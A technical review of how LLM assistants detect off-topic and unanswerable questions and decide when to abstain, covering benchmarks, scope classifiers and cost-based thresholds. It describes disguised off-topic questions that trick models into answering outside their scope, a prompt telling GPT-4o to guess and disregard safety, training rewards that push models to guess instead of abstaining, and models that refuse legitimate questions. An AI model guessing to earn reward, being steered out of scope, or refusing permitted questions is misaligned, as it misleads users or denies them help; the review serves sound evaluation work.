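Models can also be right when the context is insufficient. Joren and colleagues estimate that, on the larger benchmarks, the three strongest models answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly. Sometimes the model had learned the answer in training, and sometimes the passages supplied one step and the model supplied the rest. On yes-or-no questions, a guess has an even chance of being correct. On the hand-labelled questions, which depended more on their contexts, the same models were right only 10% to 23% of the time.

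For a general assistant, refusing whenever the context is insufficient would therefore discard many correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead combine the judgement of whether the context is sufficient with the model's confidence to decide whether to abstain. The vaccine assistant's operator has a stronger reason to refuse, because it wants every medical claim to come from an expert-written passage.

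A separate check seems worthwhile because retrieved text can make models less likely to abstain. In one comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without any passages and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Some of that fall is desirable, since the passages answer many of the questions. But Gemini still answered 40.4% of the hand-labelled questions with insufficient contexts incorrectly.

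### When a failed search looks like a missing fact

A sufficiency judge evaluates only the passages the retriever found. If it labels them insufficient, the knowledge base may lack the fact, or the retriever may have missed the passage that contains it. Someone might ask about "keeling over after a jab" when the relevant passage uses only the term "vasovagal syncope". If the retriever misses that passage, even a perfect judge would label the results insufficient, and the assistant would wrongly treat the knowledge base as having nothing on fainting.

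An assistant could often say that its sources don't cover a question when they do. Suppose the knowledge base supports answers to 900 of every 1,000 questions, and the retriever misses the necessary passage for 10% of those 900. The judge would then see 190 insufficient contexts, 90 because retrieval failed and 100 because the knowledge base lacks the facts. If the assistant told all 190 people that its sources didn't cover their question, it would be wrong nearly half the time. Saying "I couldn't find this in my sources" would be accurate in all 190 cases.

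The same uncertainty affects some test sets. UAEval4RAG labels a fact as missing after checking only the passages its retriever returns, and Liu and colleagues check the top ten. If the search missed a passage containing the answer, the label is wrong, and a system that finds the answer with a better retriever would lose marks. Writing the questions from recent outside articles makes such errors less likely but doesn't rule them out.

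Before it abstains, an assistant can search again with different wording, or with a keyword search that doesn't rely on embeddings. Taking more passages from the same ranking may help less. When Joren and colleagues extended contexts from 2,000 to 6,000 tokens, the share of contexts judged sufficient rose modestly, and extending them to 10,000 made almost no difference. The operator can also have someone search the knowledge base by hand for answers to a sample of the questions the judge rejected. If the answer is there, the retriever needs to be improved, and if it isn't, the experts may need to write a new passage.

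## Judging a question against a written scope

Some assistants have no knowledge base to compare a question with. The operator writes a system prompt, such as "Answer only questions about COVID-19 vaccines", and a language model answers from what it learned in training. A detector then has only the prompt to go on, so its input is a pair, the scope text *S* and the user's question *U*:

*F*(*S*, *U*) = 1 if *U* is off-topic relative to *S*, and 0 otherwise

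"How do I make lentil soup?" should get a 1 when paired with the vaccine prompt and a 0 when paired with a prompt for a cooking assistant. A detector that has learned to compare a question with a prompt could in principle work for any assistant, including a new one with no users yet.

The simplest arrangement is to instruct the answering model, in its system prompt, to refuse questions outside the scope. This adds no component and no delay. But the same model then has to both answer helpfully and enforce the scope, the user's text can interfere with the operator's instructions, and the operator gets no score to set a threshold on. A separate check avoids these problems. It can be a small trained classifier or another call to a language model that only labels the question. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* describes the second kind of check, using a language model already in the help desk's pipeline.

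### A classifier trained on invented pairs

*A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (Chua, Chan and Khoo, 2024) describes a classifier developed at Singapore's Government Technology Agency for assistants that have no user data yet. GPT-4o generated more than two million pairs of system prompts and user questions for it. The system prompts covered many kinds of assistant, and each came with both on-topic and off-topic questions. The team added random seed words for variety and asked for some very short and some multilingual messages.

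The team trained two versions on part of this data. The bi-encoder embeds the scope and the question separately, then compares the two results in a few extra layers. The cross-encoder joins the scope and the question into one text, so it can relate each word of the question to each word of the scope from the start. Both output a probability that the question is off-topic. This table gives results on 17,201 pairs held out from training, with off-topic questions as the positive class:

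| Method | AUROC | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained cross-encoder | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Trained bi-encoder | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4o mini, asked only to label the question | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4o, policing itself | – | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Cosine similarity of scope and question | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.59 |

Cosine similarity looks worse here than it needs to because its threshold was too permissive. It missed 58% of the off-topic questions and wrongly flagged only about 1% of the on-topic ones, so a stricter threshold would probably have given a better F1. The gap in AUROC, 0.99 against 0.89, is a fairer comparison. However, no threshold can fix the way similarity handles exclusions. If the operator adds "Do not discuss ivermectin" to the prompt, a question about ivermectin becomes more similar to the prompt even though it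 is now out of scope.

GPT-4o scored only four points below the best classifier when it screened questions itself. On this evidence, the main advantages of a separate classifier are that it gives a probability and takes only about 0.03 seconds per question on an older graphics processor.

The test favours the classifiers because GPT-4o wrote both the training pairs and the test pairs. On 29,635 pairs written by another model, Llama 3.1 405B, recall was 0.94 for the cross-encoder and 0.90 for the bi-encoder. The team also paired harmful requests from existing collections with randomly chosen scopes. Such requests should be off-topic for almost any specialised assistant, yet the cross-encoder caught only 83% of those from HarmBench and 74% of those from a set of locally relevant harmful prompts. The bi-encoder, despite doing worse on the model-written pairs, caught 99% and 86%.

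Another test is hard to interpret. It mixed attempts to break a model's safety rules with benign requests, and the classifier was supposed to pass the benign ones. But the team gave the benign requests random scopes too, so most of them were presumably off-topic, and a perfect scope classifier would have flagged them.

Chua and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't suit an open-ended scope such as "Chat about anything". No question is irrelevant to that prompt, so GPT-4o can't generate correct off-topic examples for training the classifier. "Help our customers" is nearly as unsuitable because it excludes some questions without specifying which. A model generating examples would have to guess, and the classifier would learn those guesses. A scope can also restrict the task instead of the subject. If an assistant's job is to summarise text that users paste in, summarising an article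 about soup is within scope but writing one isn't, so the training pairs would need to vary the task while keeping the subject the same.

### Real questions to a bank's chatbot

Real off-topic questions appear to be much harder to detect than invented ones. Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *Fence*, tested detectors at JPMorgan Chase on 200 real queries to a chatbot for questions about a cash-management product. Human annotators had labelled 154 of the queries on topic and 46 off topic.

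Fence trains a small language model for one scope only, so the scope is built into the model and changing it means retraining. The off-topic training examples come from a loop of three language-model steps:

1. A generator writes off-topic queries from a description of the scope and a sample of real queries.
2. A discriminator sees one real and one generated query, guesses which is real and gives its reasons.
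3. An optimiser rewrites the generator's prompt to remove whatever gave the generated queries away.

The team trained the chatbot's detector on 250 real on-topic queries and 250 generated off-topic ones. The table below gives accuracy and macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for on-topic and off-topic queries. The last row is a calculation for comparison.

| Detector | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
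|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, trained with Fence | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 3 1B, untrained | 0.77 | 0.44 |
| Flagging nothing at all | 0.77 | 0.44 |

Untrained Gemma has the same scores as a detector that never flags anything. From the other figures, we can calculate that GPT-5.2 caught about 2 of the 46 off-topic queries and wrongly flagged about 12 on-topic ones. The Fence detector caught about 22 and wrongly flagged about 24, a false-refusal rate of roughly 15%. It was clearly the best of these detectors, but it missed more than half of the off-topic queries.

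GPT-4o caught 97% of the off-topic questions in the Singapore test, and GPT-5.2 is a much newer model, so the difference probably lies in the questions. The invented off-topic questions included requests as remote as asking a healthcare assistant for a Python program. Someone using a bank's cash-management chatbot is more likely to ask about another of the bank's services. Another language model wrote the prompt for GPT-5.2, and the boundary in that prompt may also have differed from the annotators'. Lakara and colleagues suggest that the constraints of a specialised application are hard to capture in a single general prompt.

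The detector could also learn a shortcut, recognising generated text instead of off-topic questions, because every on-topic training example was real and every off-topic one was generated. More realistic generated queries make this shortcut less useful, which may be why the loop helped so much. With training data from a single pass of the generator, macro F1 was only 0.45. A similar problem arose within the loop when the team let the optimiser rewrite the discriminator's prompt as well. The discriminator drifted from looking for generated text to looking for harmful text, so the team had to keep that prompt fixed.

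### Twenty-one assistants that police themselves

*OffTopicEval* tests the simplest arrangement, in which the answering model enforces its own scope. The researchers wrote system prompts for 21 assistants. One helps bank customers check balances and activate cards, and another compares hotels. Each prompt lists what the assistant may and may not do, gives a fixed refusal message, and shows examples of good replies.

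Each assistant received 50 questions within its scope, which GPT-5 wrote and three annotators checked. All the assistants also received the same 3,351 off-topic questions, taken from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and filtered for relevance. The researchers also tested a disguised version of each off-topic question, which a language model had rewritten to look as if it were within the assistant's scope while keeping the underlying question the same.

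The benchmark's "operational safety" score combines the share of proper questions accepted, *A*, with the average refusal rate on plain and disguised off-topic questions, *R*. It is their harmonic mean:

*OS* = 2*AR* / (*A* + *R*), where *R* = (*R*<sub>plain</sub> + *R*<sub>disguised</sub>) / 2

Qwen-3 235B, a large open model, accepted 99.05% of proper questions. It refused 99.32% of plain off-topic questions but only 28.70% of disguised ones. Its *R* is (99.32 + 28.70)/2 = 64.01, and its score is 2 × 99.05 × 64.01 / (99.05 + 64.01) = 77.77.

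These are the English results for some of the models, in percent except for the score:

| Model | Proper questions accepted | Plain off-topic refused | Disguised off-topic refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.81 | 95.14 | 95.24 | 97.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.76 | 99.90 | 99.19 | 97.09 |
| GPT-5 | 99.05 | 98.38 | 63.35 | 89.04 |
| Mistral 24B | 73.14 | 99.91 | 76.44 | 79.96 |
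| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.67 | 98.86 | 37.32 | 79.90 |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.05 | 99.32 | 28.70 | 77.77 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.32 | 80.42 | 35.82 | 73.33 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.90 | 7.90 | 77.96 | 60.05 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.62 | 69.73 | 4.21 | 53.93 |

Mistral 24B would be a poor choice for most services, even though it has the best score of the open models in this table. Given 950 proper questions and 50 plain off-topic ones, Mistral would refuse about 255 of the proper questions and Qwen-3 235B about 9, while both would refuse essentially all of the off-topic ones. If all 50 off-topic questions were disguised, Qwen would answer about 36 of them and Mistral about 12. Mistral would therefore prevent 24 unwanted answers but wrongly refuse 246 more proper questions. That might be worth it for an assistant under constant attack, but hardly for one that mostly serves ordinary customers.

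The score doesn't show this because it gives disguised off-topic questions as much weight as plain ones, and real users rarely disguise their questions. A model that accepted every on-topic question, refused every plain off-topic one and accepted every disguised one would score only 66.7. An operator should look at the three rates separately and weight them by the traffic the assistant gets.

Some of Mistral's strictness also comes from the prompts. When the researchers gave it only the first of eight paragraphs in each system prompt, it accepted 90.57% of proper questions and refused 88.90% of plain off-topic ones, but only 6.76% of disguised ones. As they restored the other paragraphs, it refused more off-topic questions but accepted fewer proper ones. Longer prompts raised Llama 3.3 70B's refusals of plain off-topic questions from 18.38% with one paragraph to 84.64% with six, but the rate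 fell to 70.69% with all eight.

Claude 3.5 Haiku was unusual in refusing far more of the disguised questions (77.96%) than the plain ones (7.90%), perhaps because the plain exam questions were harmless and the disguise itself triggered refusals. Testing only one kind of off-topic question would have given very misleading results for this model.

*OffTopicEval* appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, but it tested only models from 2025 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published a retest on newer ones. The strongest closed models already scored close to the maximum, so their successors may well have little trouble with this disguise. They might still fail on others, because *OffTopicEval* also reports a further variation that got both GPT-5 and Claude Opus to answer a coding question outside their scope. Small, cheap models did much worse, and operators of narrow assistants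 have good reason to choose them.

#### One lapse leads to others

The researchers also tested how an assistant behaves after being fooled. They gave an HR assistant a disguised off-topic question that the model was likely to accept, then a second off-topic question. Llama 3.3 70B's refusal rate on the second question fell from 99.60% to 52.99% when that question was plain, and from 68.92% to 2.79% when it was disguised. Mistral 24B still refused 99.27% of plain questions, but its refusal rate on disguised ones fell from 92.92% to 29.17%.

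This probably happens because the earlier exchange stays in the conversation and serves as an example to follow. A separate classifier that sees only the scope and the latest question would avoid this problem, but it would struggle with a short follow-up such as "Is it safe?"

#### Mixed results from step-by-step reasoning

Seven Qwen-3 models took the test with and without "thinking", in which a model writes out its reasoning before it replies. Thinking made five of them worse at refusing and two better. The 32B model's score, for instance, fell from 71.61 to 34.17. The two that improved were the 30B model, which rose from 65.10 to 88.64, and the 4B model, which rose from 50.92 to 78.74. The paper bases its conclusion that reasoning makes models worse at refusing on the average scores.

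For the two sizes that improved, the researchers compared separately released thinking and non-thinking models. For each of the other five, they list one model that ran in both modes. So the damage may come from how Qwen trained the dual-mode models rather than from reasoning itself.

### Reminding the model of its scope

The same team tried two instructions that the operator's software can add after the user's question. The first tells the model to forget the text above and return to the system prompt. The second tells it to reduce the question to its simplest form before deciding, which should strip away a disguise. This table gives the effect of each, in percent:

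| Model | Added instruction | Proper questions accepted | Plain off-topic refused | Disguised off-topic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 99.62 | 69.73 | 4.21 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Return to the system prompt | 98.29 | 98.40 | 85.43 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Simplify the question | 91.43 | 96.54 | 37.09 |
| GPT-5 | None | 99.05 | 98.38 | 63.35 |
| GPT-5 | Return to the system prompt | 98.19 | 99.33 | 73.36 |
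| GPT-5 | Simplify the question | 98.40 | 98.86 | 74.52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | None | 96.67 | 98.86 | 37.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Return to the system prompt | 56.57 | 100 | 93.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Simplify the question | 81.93 | 100 | 70.56 |

One added instruction helped Llama 3.3 70B more than any other change the team tried, with almost no drop in its acceptance of proper questions. GPT-5 gained about ten points on disguised questions. But the paper's claim that such instructions leave helpfulness largely intact doesn't hold for every model. With the reminder to return to the system prompt, Flash-Lite refused more than 40% of proper questions. With the same reminder, Mistral 24B became slightly more accepting in English but accepted only 30.48% of proper questions in Chinese and 18.57% in Hindi. An operator should therefore test the reminder on the model and languages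 the assistant will use.

Both instructions also require the model to begin its reply with a yes or no on whether it will answer the question. This may account for some of the improvement, because a model that must decide first does much the same job as a separate classifier.

Training the answering model was less successful. The team fine-tuned two models on 2,000 questions from ten invented assistants, with ordinary answers to in-scope questions and a fixed refusal for the rest. Gemma 3 27B's score fell from 63.78 to 58.20. Qwen-3 4B's fell from 50.92 to 8.89, because it then refused almost nothing. Ten scopes may be too few to teach a model that the scope matters, and the Singapore team's data covered far more. A small classifier also only has to learn to judge scope, while a model that must answer questions too can drift back to answering all of them.

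### Unanswerable questions and reasoning training

A question can be well within the written scope and still be one the assistant can't answer. Without retrieved passages to check, only the model can detect such questions. *AbstentionBench* measures how often models detect them. It has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, including questions with false premises, missing details and answers that nobody knows. In one example, a dog's owner asks how much of a drug to give at the prescribed 5 milligrams per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight.

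Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters did about as well as the version with 8 billion. Results depended much more on the dataset, and ranged from almost perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on a set of medical cases. No model was best on every dataset. Small differences between models mean little, because the automatic judge agreed with human labels only 88% of the time. The models tested are also old now (GPT-4o and o1 were among the strongest).

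The more important finding is that models abstained 24% less on average after reasoning training. The researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from: DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning models did worse even on mathematics and science, where the researchers had made questions unanswerable by deleting information needed to solve them. The models often invented the missing information.

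When the researchers let s1.1 reason for longer, its answers to solvable problems became more accurate, but its abstention on unanswerable ones stayed flat or got worse. Its written reasoning often expressed doubt that the final answer left out.

The researchers suspect that the rewards used in training are the cause. If a model earns 1 point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0, so training favours the guess. In a series of models released after successive stages of training, abstention improved through most stages and then dropped after the stage that used this kind of reward.

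A system prompt describing when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models, without causing many more wrong abstentions. An operator can add one at no cost, though the researchers doubt it gives models any real ability to reason about uncertainty.

### Rewarding a useful "I don't know"

If the rewards are the problem, changing them should help. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5 3B, with rewards for abstaining as well as answering. They first had it imitate 4,600 worked examples, some of which ended in an abstention and an explanation of what was missing. Then they trained it by reinforcement learning on a mixture in which about 30% of the questions were unanswerable. Leaving aside a bonus for correct formatting, the rewards were:

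| The model's reply | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", with the right explanation | −1 | 1 |
| "I don't know", with a wrong explanation | −1 | 0.3 |

Suppose the model assigns probability *p* to a question being unanswerable, would explain the gap correctly if it is, and has an even chance of answering correctly if it isn't. The average reward is then *p* − (1 − *p*) for abstaining and 0.5(1 − *p*) for answering, so abstaining is better only when *p* is above 0.6. Without the penalty for refusing an answerable question, the cutoff would drop to one third. When the team removed this penalty, the model refused 82.4% of unanswerable questions but also 36.2% of answerable ones.

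The model did better with the penalty. The figures below are percentages on the team's own test. "Explains the gap" is the share of all unanswerable questions on which the model both abstained and correctly identified the problem.

| Model | Abstains on unanswerable | Explains the gap | Abstains on answerable | Accuracy on answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, before training | 9.4 | 0.6 | 18.8 | 48.8 |
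| Qwen2.5 3B, with five examples in its prompt | 59.2 | 44.4 | 23.2 | 50.4 |
| Abstain-R1 | 68.1 | 55.1 | 20.4 | 57.2 |
| Abstain-R1, trained without unanswerable questions | 4.4 | 3.1 | 0.5 | 67.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.2 | 46.5 | 8.5 | 78.6 |

Abstain-R1 abstained on more unanswerable questions than DeepSeek-R1, a far larger reasoning model, and more often explained what was missing. The explanation is often the most useful part for users, because if they learn that the dog's weight is missing, they can supply it.

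Learning to abstain made the model worse on answerable questions, at least in a model this small. The version trained without unanswerable questions was about ten points more accurate and almost never refused a question it should have answered. Liang and colleagues conclude that the training preserves performance on answerable questions. That is true compared with the original model, but the original already had a high rate of false refusals, so the version trained without unanswerable questions is a fairer comparison.

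Prompting also achieved much of the benefit without training. Including five examples in the prompt, only one of them unanswerable, raised abstention on unanswerable questions from 9.4% to 59.2%, so an operator should probably try that before training.

The improvement was much smaller on questions from unfamiliar sources. The team built its own test from the same collections as the worked examples, with some additional mathematics problems. On Abstain-QA, a benchmark the model had not seen in training, abstention rose only from 30.0% to 40.1%. None of these tests gave the model a scope to enforce, so they don't show whether the vaccine assistant would decline a request for soup. An operator who wants a model to abstain reliably would probably need to train it on unanswerable and off-topic questions from the service where it will be used.

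## From a detector's score to a decision to abstain

A detector's score becomes a decision only when someone chooses a threshold. A stricter threshold blocks more bad answers but also more good ones. The right balance depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is.

### Coverage and risk

Coverage is the share of questions that a system answers, and risk is the error rate among the questions it answers. Suppose an assistant drafts answers to ten questions, four of the drafts are wrong, and each draft has a confidence score. With invented scores, the operator might have these options:

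| Answer if confidence is at least | Answered | Wrong | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 0 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 6 | 1 | 60% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 80% | 25% |
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 100% | 40% |

A risk–coverage curve plots these pairs for every threshold. Researchers usually summarise the curve by the area under it, where smaller is better, or by the highest coverage at a chosen risk. In this example, an operator who can accept a risk of 25% can let the system answer 80% of the questions.

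The area depends on both the system's accuracy and the quality of its confidence scores. A system with an error rate of 5% has a small area even if its confidence scores are random. Low coverage isn't necessarily a fault. *I-CALM* (2026), a method for prompting language models to abstain, treats a withheld answer as a gain if it would have been wrong, and counts only indiscriminate abstention as failure.

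### The cost rule

Let *p* be the probability that an answer is correct, and suppose a correct answer costs nothing. Answering then has an average cost of (1 − *p*) times the cost of an error. Abstaining has a fixed cost, since the user leaves without an answer. The system should answer when

(1 − *p*) *c*<sub>error</sub> ≤ *c*<sub>abstain</sub>, or equivalently *p* ≥ 1 − *c*<sub>abstain</sub> / *c*<sub>error</sub>

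*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this kind of rule to a 1970 paper by Chow. If the penalty is 1 for abstaining and 10 for an error, the system should answer when *p* is at least 0.9. At *p* = 0.8, the expected penalty for answering is 2, twice the penalty for abstaining. At *p* = 0.95, it is 0.5. If the penalties for abstaining and for an error were equal, the threshold would be zero and the system should always answer.

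A wrong answer about a toddler's dose could do far more harm than one about who invented the vaccine, so one assistant may need several thresholds for abstaining.

The cost rule is stricter than a limit on risk. With a threshold of 0.9 and accurate probabilities, every answer has at least a 90% chance of being correct, so the risk is at most 10% and usually well below that. A system that only has to keep its risk under 10% can give some answers that are probably wrong, as long as it also answers enough easy questions to offset them.

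The rule also needs calibrated scores, meaning, for example, that answers with a score of 0.9 are correct nine times in ten. The risk–coverage curve depends only on the order of the scores. An operator without calibrated scores can set the threshold using test questions with known answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) estimates the error rate among accepted answers at each threshold, computes an upper confidence bound for it, and picks the most permissive threshold whose bound is within the operator's limit. If 10 of 200 accepted answers are wrong, the observed error rate is 5%, but an exact 95% upper bound is a little over 8%, so that threshold would fail a limit of 6%.

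Operators should check which error rate a guarantee covers. Some methods limit the share of all questions that receive a wrong answer. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that this differs from the error rate among the answers the system gives. If 5% of all questions receive a wrong answer and the system answers only half of them, one in ten of its answers is wrong.

These guarantees assume that new questions resemble the test questions. Questions from outside the domain break that assumption.

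### Selective question answering under domain shift

*Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) introduced a test in which a system had to answer as many questions as possible while keeping its accuracy high. The questions came from both inside and outside the distribution of the answering model's training data.

The answering model was BERT, an early language model, trained on SQuAD 1.1, in which the answer to each question is a span of words in a Wikipedia paragraph. The outside questions came from five other datasets, including trivia, news and search questions. In each experiment, one of these datasets supplied "known" outside questions, which the developers could use to prepare the system, and another supplied "unknown" ones, which appeared only in the test. The test set had 4,000 SQuAD questions and 4,000 unknown ones, and the team averaged its results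 over all 20 pairings of known and unknown datasets.

The baseline, MaxProb, uses the probability that the model gives its chosen answer as the confidence score. These probabilities were lower on average for outside questions, but not low enough to reflect the drop in accuracy. When MaxProb was 0.6, the model was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and about 45% of the time on outside questions. No single threshold suits both groups, so MaxProb answers too many outside questions and too few SQuAD questions.

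#### The calibrator

To correct this, Kamath and colleagues trained a second model, a calibrator, to predict whether BERT's answer was correct. The calibrator was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It used seven features: the length of the passage, the length of the answer and BERT's five highest answer probabilities. They trained it on 1,600 SQuAD questions that BERT had not trained on and 1,600 known outside questions, and tuned it on another 400 of each.

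The table gives coverage in percent when 80% or 90% of the answers given are correct.

| Method | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 48.2 | 21.1 |
| MaxProb, with BERT also trained on known outside questions | 51.8 | 22.8 |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7 | 26.7 |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and known outside questions | 56.1 | 29.4 |
| Best possible | 74.9 | 66.6 |

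BERT's accuracy limits the coverage possible when 80% of accepted answers must be correct. BERT was right on 81% of SQuAD questions and, on average, 39% of outside ones, or about 60% of the mixture. A perfect confidence score would accept all of those correct answers, then add wrong ones until they made up a fifth of the total. Coverage would then be 60%/0.8, or about 75%. The calibrator closed less than a third of the gap between MaxProb and this limit.

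A calibrator trained on SQuAD alone already reached 53.7%, so the known outside questions account for only 2.4 points of the calibrator's gain. They helped most when they resembled the unknown ones. For example, with two datasets built from web snippets, training the calibrator on either one helped with the other, but no other dataset helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

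Another option is to run BERT 30 times with random parts of the network switched off and average the probabilities. This reached 57.5% coverage at 80% accuracy without a calibrator or outside data, and adding the calibrator raised coverage to 60.0%. The drawback is that it takes 30 times the computation.

The calibrator might help an assistant like VIRA less than it did in these experiments. Removing passage length from the features cut coverage from 56.1% to 51.7%, partly because passages in different datasets tend to have different lengths. VIRA's answers are all short, so their length would be of little use in judging whether a question is familiar.

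The error rates are also somewhat too high. Kamath and colleagues examined 100 confident answers on TriviaQA that had been marked wrong and found that 62 were acceptable answers or slightly different spans of the right words.

#### What has replaced these models

Current systems usually generate answers instead of selecting a span, so researchers use other confidence scores. One is the probability of the generated text. Another, P(True), is the probability the model assigns to "true" when asked whether its proposed answer is correct. A third, semantic entropy, measures how much several sampled answers differ in meaning.

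None of these scores works everywhere. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), the small model Qwen-7B reached 46.3% coverage at 10% error on the science questions of ARC-Challenge when it checked its own answers, compared with 0.9% when the score was the average log-probability of the answer text. On TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, self-checking reduced error at 80% coverage only from 44.4% to 39.5%, while summing the log-probabilities reduced it to 37.5%. Two other small models did worse when they checked their own answers.

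An alternative is to train the answering model to abstain, as the Abstain-R1 team did. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compared a model trained to abstain with a different method, TruthRL, to a confidence threshold on the same starting model. At equal coverage, the trained model made fewer errors. When the threshold used a good confidence score, however, most of the trained model's advantage came from answering better, and it was not much better at identifying which answers were wrong. The operator can also change a separate threshold without retraining the model.

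Moving to a new dataset remains a problem. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* fits a calibrator for a language model on TriviaQA and applies it to Natural Questions without refitting. The paper acknowledges that its calibration offers no comparable statistical guarantee when the dataset changes.

### Is it too cautious to refuse every outside question?

Kamath and colleagues argue that abstaining on every outside question is too cautious, because models get many of them right. BERT's accuracy on the five outside datasets ranged from 18% to 48%. To test their argument, the team trained an outlier detector on the same features and data as the calibrator, but had it predict whether a question came from SQuAD instead of whether BERT's answer was right. When they used its output as the confidence score, the system could answer only 37.9% of questions at 80% accuracy, fewer than with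 MaxProb.

Much of that poor result must come from detection errors rather than from the policy of refusing outside questions. With a perfect detector, the system would have refused every outside question and answered the 4,000 SQuAD questions with 81% accuracy. Its coverage would have been 50%, slightly better than MaxProb's and only six points below the calibrator's.

The overall accuracy also hides a large difference between the two groups. When the calibrator's overall accuracy was 80%, it was right on 89% of the SQuAD questions it answered but only 60% of the outside questions it answered. If the penalty is 1 for abstaining and 10 for a wrong answer, answering those outside questions would incur an average penalty of 4 per question, compared with 1 for abstaining.

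Still, a better model could be 99% accurate on questions outside the domain, and the cost rule would then favour answering them. In high-stakes use, however, even a correct answer may be unacceptable if nothing in the knowledge base supports it. Users of a medical assistant, for example, can't tell a lucky answer from one that experts vetted. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues take this view and allow an answer only when the knowledge base supports it.

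We can add this to the cost rule. If a correct but unsupported answer costs *u*, the system should answer an unsupported question only when

(1 − *p*) *c*<sub>error</sub> + *p* *u* ≤ *c*<sub>abstain</sub>

With costs of 1 and 10 and *u* = 0.5, the threshold rises from 0.9 to about 0.95. If *u* is greater than 1, abstaining is better even when the model is certain to be right. So the disagreement is mostly about *u*. For a trivia assistant, *u* is close to zero, and Kamath and colleagues are right. When a pharmacist asks a vaccine assistant how cold to keep a vial, *u* is probably above the cost of abstaining, because the pharmacist can call the manufacturer.

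Abstaining can be a mistake too, and some models already abstain too much. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), a test of language models in RAG systems, Claude Sonnet 4 was good at abstaining when it should, but it also tended to abstain when the passages contained the answer. A strict rule that the passages must support the answer can add to such refusals.

### How good are answers to outside questions?

In the ratings by Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues described earlier, a RAG system's replies were less relevant when questions fell outside its knowledge base, but their measured correctness hardly changed. GPT-4o had reworded the 150 inside questions to sound like real users, and the 150 outside questions came from the 4chan attack. For each question, the system retrieved ten similar entries, kept the best three and had GPT-4o write a reply. Two people and GPT-4o rated each reply. The pattern was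 the same when either of two open models wrote the replies instead of GPT-4o.

The team chose a first prompt that produced as many answers as possible, leaving only 19 of the 300 questions unanswered. For those 19, a second prompt told GPT-4o to guess when the passages lacked the information and to disregard safety, which produced 16 more answers. An ordinary assistant without such prompts would probably have refused more of the questions.

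The finding on correctness is weaker than it looks because GPT-4o's instructions for rating correctness included only the answer, not the question. A true statement about vaccines could therefore score 5 without addressing the question. In Kamath and colleagues' test, such a reply would count as an error. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) also counts a factual reply as an error if it is taken from related material but does not address the query.

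The main result for correctness also leaves out 18 replies that the team considered impossible to judge scientifically. With these included, GPT-4o's average correctness rating was 4.75 for inside questions and 4.47 for outside ones, a statistically significant difference. The human ratings still showed almost no difference between the two groups.

#### The questions that the detector let through

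The overlapping-clouds detector let through 102 of the 150 outside questions. Surprisingly, these received better-rated answers than the 48 it stopped:

| Questions | Number | Relevance, human ratings | Relevance, GPT-4o | Correctness, human ratings | Correctness, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside, let through | 102 | 4.54 | 4.41 | 4.34 | 4.80 |
| Outside, stopped | 48 | 4.04 | 3.54 | 4.30 | 3.75 |
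| Inside, let through | 134 | 4.75 | 4.66 | 4.39 | 4.82 |
| Inside, stopped | 16 | 4.34 | 4.19 | 3.75 | 4.19 |

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues conclude that the detector errs towards safer and more useful replies. A simpler explanation is that it lets through questions close to the vaccine material, so retrieval finds at least related passages. A few of the 102 questions were also probably answerable from the knowledge base. GPT-4o used as a detector shows the same pattern. The 61 outside questions it let through had a human relevance rating of 4.59, against 4.24 for those it stopped.

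The table suggests that the detector's mistakes do less harm than their number implies. But nobody rated whether the passages supported each reply, so a relevant and accurate reply drawn from GPT-4o's training would score well even if the system was supposed to use only vetted material. A highly relevant reply to a hostile request can also be worse than an irrelevant one.

The 16 inside questions that the detector stopped also had worse answers than the other inside questions, although 16 is a small sample. If this holds more widely, some false refusals do little harm, because the system would have answered those questions badly.

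### When outside questions are rare

Even a good detector's precision depends on the mix of questions, as the first section showed. If 50 of every 1,000 questions are outside ones, a detector with a recall of 95% and a false-refusal rate of 5% would refuse 47.5 of them and 47.5 proper questions (5% of 950), so half of its refusals would be wrong.

The balance shifts as the share of outside questions changes:

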